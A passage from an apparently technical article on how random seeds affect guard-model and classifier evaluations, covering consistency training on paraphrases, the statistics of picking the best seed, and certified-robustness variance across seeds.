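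Results on unfamiliar writing styles were mixed. Pinneri and Louizos tested paraphrases in styles absent from training, including legal language and pirate talk. After training, verdicts changed less often for all six models on responses they had confidently classified as unsafe. On responses confidently classified as safe, verdicts changed less often for three models and more often for the other three. The larger Granite Guardian model's rate of changed verdicts on these responses rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

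These results measure variation across wordings within a checkpoint, not variation across seeds. Two checkpoints can each give the same verdict on every paraphrase of a prompt and still disagree with each other. The training target also comes from the model's own scores, so a checkpoint that misclassifies most of a set of paraphrases may learn to misclassify all of them.

Consistency training could increase the seed spread on some stress sets. Suppose a set contains 100 paraphrases of one harmless prompt, and 30% of runs flag each paraphrase. If each run's verdicts are independent across paraphrases, the false-positive rate has a standard deviation across runs of 4.6 points. If each run instead gives all the paraphrases the same verdict, its rate is either 0% or 100%, and the standard deviation is 46 points. Consistency training reduces the seed spread only if it also makes different runs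 classify the prompt the same way.

### Choosing the best seed

Developers who have trained several checkpoints can deploy the best one, but they can't expect its seed number to work well on other tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* reports that no seed was consistently better across its 13 tasks, despite a popular belief that 42 is a good seed.

Whether a checkpoint that scores well on the selection set also scores well on a set of new inputs depends on the correlation r between runs' scores on the two sets. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs on the selection set leads the mean by an average of 1.54 standard deviations on that set and 1.54r on the new one. Choosing the best run also cuts the standard deviation of the score on the new set by about a quarter if r is 0.8, but has no effect on it if r is zero.

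Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured this correlation for a strict kind of robustness. They trained ten small image classifiers on handwritten digits and ten on photographs of Mars that may show frost. For each of 100 test images, they used a program to try to prove that no pixel change smaller than a given size could alter the classifier's answer. The digit classifiers' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points, but at one size, the share of images for which the proof succeeded had a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

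Le and Cao then split the 100 images in half and compared each classifier's results on the two halves. The correlation was between 0.97 and 0.99 for digits, depending on the size of the change, but between 0.31 and 0.83 for Mars.

The difference between the datasets is largely what the seed spreads would predict. Let V be the variance across seeds on the whole set, and let L² = p(1 − p)/n be the most that independent variation could contribute. The shared part is then at least V − L². Each half has only n/2 items, so its independent part can be up to 2L². If the halves are alike, the correlation between them is therefore at least

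(V − L²)/(V + L²).

| Images | Size of change | Seed spread (points) | L (points) | Minimum correlation | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.007 | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

A seed that scores well on the test set will therefore also score well on similar inputs when the spread is far above L. If the spread is close to L, much of that seed's advantage may come from the particular test items, as Jordan found for ordinary image accuracy.

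For DeBERTa's false alarms on the public harmless prompts, the formula gives a correlation of at least 0.84, although five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A run that raises few false alarms on half of these prompts should therefore also raise few on the other half. But its false-alarm rate on the prompts written for the benchmark would be close to a random draw, because the rates on the two sets of prompts had a correlation of only about 0.03 across runs.

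Kramár and colleagues tested selection under distribution shift on a larger scale. They trained each type of probe with 100 seeds, which is practical because probes are so small, and kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on validation data. All the test sets differed from the training and validation data. The chosen seed's test error was lower than the median seed's by 0.008 on average across probe types, but the median reduction was only 0.003. Replacing the simplest type of probe with the best one reduced test error by 0.039. For many types, choosing by validation error missed a seed that did much better on the test sets.

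A developer could use the stress set to pick a seed that does well on it, but the set would then no longer be a fair test. On average, the best of five DeBERTa runs would flag about six percentage points fewer of the public prompts than a typical run, but anyone who retrained with the same recipe should expect the typical rate. The chosen run's low rate would also be weak evidence of how it handles other unfamiliar inputs, since the developer picked it for doing well on these.

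Le and Cao object that choosing a seed after verification amounts to tuning the seed as a hyperparameter. The proofs for the chosen model are still valid for the images tested, but they are weaker evidence about new ones. A guard-model developer can choose a checkpoint using some stress sets and hold out another, from a different source, for one final test. That result applies only to the chosen checkpoint, so judging the training recipe requires the average over all the runs.
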